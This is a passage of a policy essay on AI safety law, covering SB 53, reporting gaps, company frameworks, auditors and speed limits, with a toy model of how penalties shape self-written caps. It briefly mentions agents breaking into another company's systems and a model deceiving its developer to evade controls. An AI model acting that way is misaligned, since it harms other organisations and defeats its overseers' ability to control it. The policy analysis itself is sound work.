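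California's lawsuit against OpenAI may rest on SB 53, since the alleged "loss of control" resembles the law's wording, but the state could also be relying on other laws. If SB 53 applied and each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $80 million, equivalent to three days' delay under the Anthropic estimate.

The Hugging Face breach also shows a gap in the reporting rules. In all three states, developers generally have to report an incident only if it kills or injures someone or a catastrophe happens. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers might not have to report agents that break into another company's systems without hurting anyone. The developer could still be liable for breaking its own framework if the framework has a rule against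 what happened.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### The motive to write looser limits

A company that is penalized for breaking its own limits has a reason to write looser ones. The standard model can illustrate how much this matters, although the calculation is an inference and uses invented numbers.

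In the earlier example of dangerous models, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, leaders have a bias of 0.2, and the public's best cap is 0.3. Suppose the company writes the cap instead. Employees, customers and legislators give it credit for strictness, worth 0.008 for each 0.1 by which it lowers the cap, but no more for going below 0.3.

If the penalty for departing from the framework is small, leaders can collect the credit for a cap of 0.3 and exceed it whenever it becomes inconvenient. If the penalty is large, they have to keep to the cap they wrote. They never want access above 0.7, so a cap set m below 0.7 gives them an average loss of (2/3)m³. Tightening the cap slightly adds to that loss at a rate of 2m² per unit and adds credit at 0.08 per unit. These rates are equal when m is 0.2, so leaders write a cap of 0.5. They switch from a strict cap that they break to a loose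 one that they keep when K, the penalty for departing, reaches 0.04.

| Departure cost K | Who writes the cap | Cap | What leaders do | Public's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | The company | 0.3 | Exceed it when θ is above 0.27 | 0.031 |
| 0.16 | The company | 0.5 | Keep to it | 0.029 |
| 0.16 | An outsider | 0.3 | Keep to it | 0.019 |

Raising the penalty barely helps the public, because leaders keep their promises but promise less. Once the penalty, K, passes 0.04, raising it further has no effect. Having an outsider set the cap helps much more. Giving leaders more credit for strictness would also help much more, since they would set a cap of 0.3 themselves if the credit were four times as large. Public rankings of safety frameworks might therefore do more than a higher penalty, if employees and customers pay attention to them.

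### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin, in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reprints, describes the compliance framework as a weaker alternative with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defends keeping the two separate as necessary for flexibility.

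Calvin is a critic of the company, but his account is compatible with the law. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, but the description needn't include a limit. Omitting one would matter because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is mostly about what its models do inside the company.

Anthropic may also have two documents simply because its voluntary policy alone would probably not satisfy California's law. The policy has no entry for cyberattacks or for nuclear and radiological weapons, and the state's definition of catastrophic risk includes all three. OpenAI may have written its separate compliance document for a similar reason.

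In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises not to weaken ASL-3 protections, to have the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve some Risk Reports, and to delay in two situations that depend on rivals. The state laws don't require any of this. If the compliance framework is the only document with legal force, Anthropic can break these promises without being fined.

SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, in any document. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a sincere promise that the company later abandons probably doesn't violate the ban. The law also defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. The Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition,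 whatever Anthropic calls it, so an Attorney General could argue that the company must comply with it as well as with the framework it published under SB 53.

Keeping two documents could benefit the public. Suppose Anthropic wrote a legal cap of 0.5 and a voluntary cap of 0.3, with departure costs of 0.16 and 0.03. Leaders would keep to the voluntary cap for the most dangerous models, and the legal cap would limit how far they could go when they broke the voluntary one. The public's average loss would be 0.021, lower than with either document alone.

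But this works only if the company still gets credit for making the legal document strict. If all the credit goes to the voluntary policy, leaders have no reason to put any limit in the legal one, and the loss returns to 0.031, the same as without the law. For internal use, Calvin's criticism suggests that Anthropic is closer to this second case.

Anthropic replaced many of the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the law may not have been the cause. The company had already moved its legal obligations to another document, so it had less need to soften the voluntary policy, and it gave other reasons for the change.

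### Outsiders who check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, though the developer may require it to work on the premises and forbid it to take notes. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have real power. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

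An honest audit would make it harder to misclassify a model, because complying with a framework includes applying its thresholds properly. But the auditor checks the developer against the developer's own rules, so a developer with a vague framework should pass easily. The developer also chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, which may make auditors reluctant to be harsh. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may expect the audits to be mild, or they may already meet the requirements and want their rivals to have to meet them too.

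A yearly audit also comes late for an industry that releases models every few months. Evaluators embedded in a company can object before a decision is final. Anthropic and OpenAI have let such evaluators in voluntarily, and Amodei wants a law to require them. In the model, they make it harder to reclassify an AI system, which may otherwise be the easiest way past a limit. But they can't block a release, and a company that invited them voluntarily can stop inviting them.

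The White House took up the idea in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it morally binding. A company that broke it might still lose the administration's goodwill, which could easily hurt it more than a $1 million fine. But that penalty depends on the administration's mood, so leaders can't know in advance how large K is.

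### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposes five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits, and pacing the frontier of AI. The first three would give outsiders better information, as the state laws try to do. The last two would limit what developers may do, and so remove some options from their delegation set.

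The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90. If a company takes 120 days to build each generation and can't start on the next until the wait is over, a 14-day wait slows it by 10% and a 60-day wait by 33%. If AI shortens the building time to 30 days, the same waits slow it by 32% and 67%. These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. Still, a fixed wait slows a company most when it is accelerating fastest, which is probably when the danger is greatest.

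A speed limit is also easier to check than a capability threshold, because an outsider needs to know when a model was finished and when the company first used it for research, but not how dangerous it is. Companies could still argue about what counts as a new model. A fixed wait also delays safe models as much as dangerous ones, because it doesn't depend on what leaders know about each model.

Amodei also says he has called since June 2026 for the government to have the power to block releases. Anthropic's draft bill for Congress seems less bold. According to Calvin, it would override significant parts of state law, apparently including states' ability to block dangerous releases, and set a very high bar for federal officials to block one. Mowshowitz thinks it isn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would replace so much state law. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic could have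 handled the bill better. He also says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

The draft shows that companies can influence the law as well as their own frameworks. A developer that drafts the federal statute proposes who may overrule the company, and with what consequences, though legislators can reject or amend the draft.

### The case against outside limits

Regulators know less about AI models than the companies that build them. Ayobami wants regulators to set common thresholds, with required actions for each, but accepts that developers are currently better placed to evaluate their models and safeguards. Regulators would still depend heavily on the companies' expertise.

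In the standard model, a regulator can set a cap somewhat too low and still leave the public better off than if leaders had full discretion. With a bias of 0.2 and every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, the best fixed cap is 0.8, and the public does worse than with no cap if the regulator sets it below about 0.65. If too much access is four times as bad as too little, the best cap is 0.6, and the regulator can go as low as about 0.31 before the public would be better off with no cap. The regulator's ignorance is therefore a strong argument against outside limits when the possible harms are ordinary, but a much weaker one when they are catastrophic and hard to reverse.

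Rules also become outdated quickly. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model below that threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to such definitions every year, but the legislature would have to pass them. Ayobami suggests letting regulators cover risky models below the threshold case by case, which would keep the rule current but give regulators more discretion of their own.

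Precise thresholds don't solve the problem either. Ayobami's illustrative scale from April 2025 puts a model at the third of four levels if a research team using it works more than twice as fast as one without it. Nineteen months later, METR's researchers disagreed about a similar threshold even after months of access to Anthropic's internal data. A regulator applying Ayobami's scale would have faced the same dispute, probably with less evidence.

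Bank regulation offers a compromise, which Ayobami also describes. Before the 2008 crisis, banks designed the economic scenarios for testing their own resilience. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve set the scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to estimate the effects. An AI regulator could similarly choose the tests and the passing scores and let developers run them. That would stop a company from picking a test that its model passes, while still using the company's expertise. Designing the tests would be harder than in banking, because regulators have seen many recessions and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.
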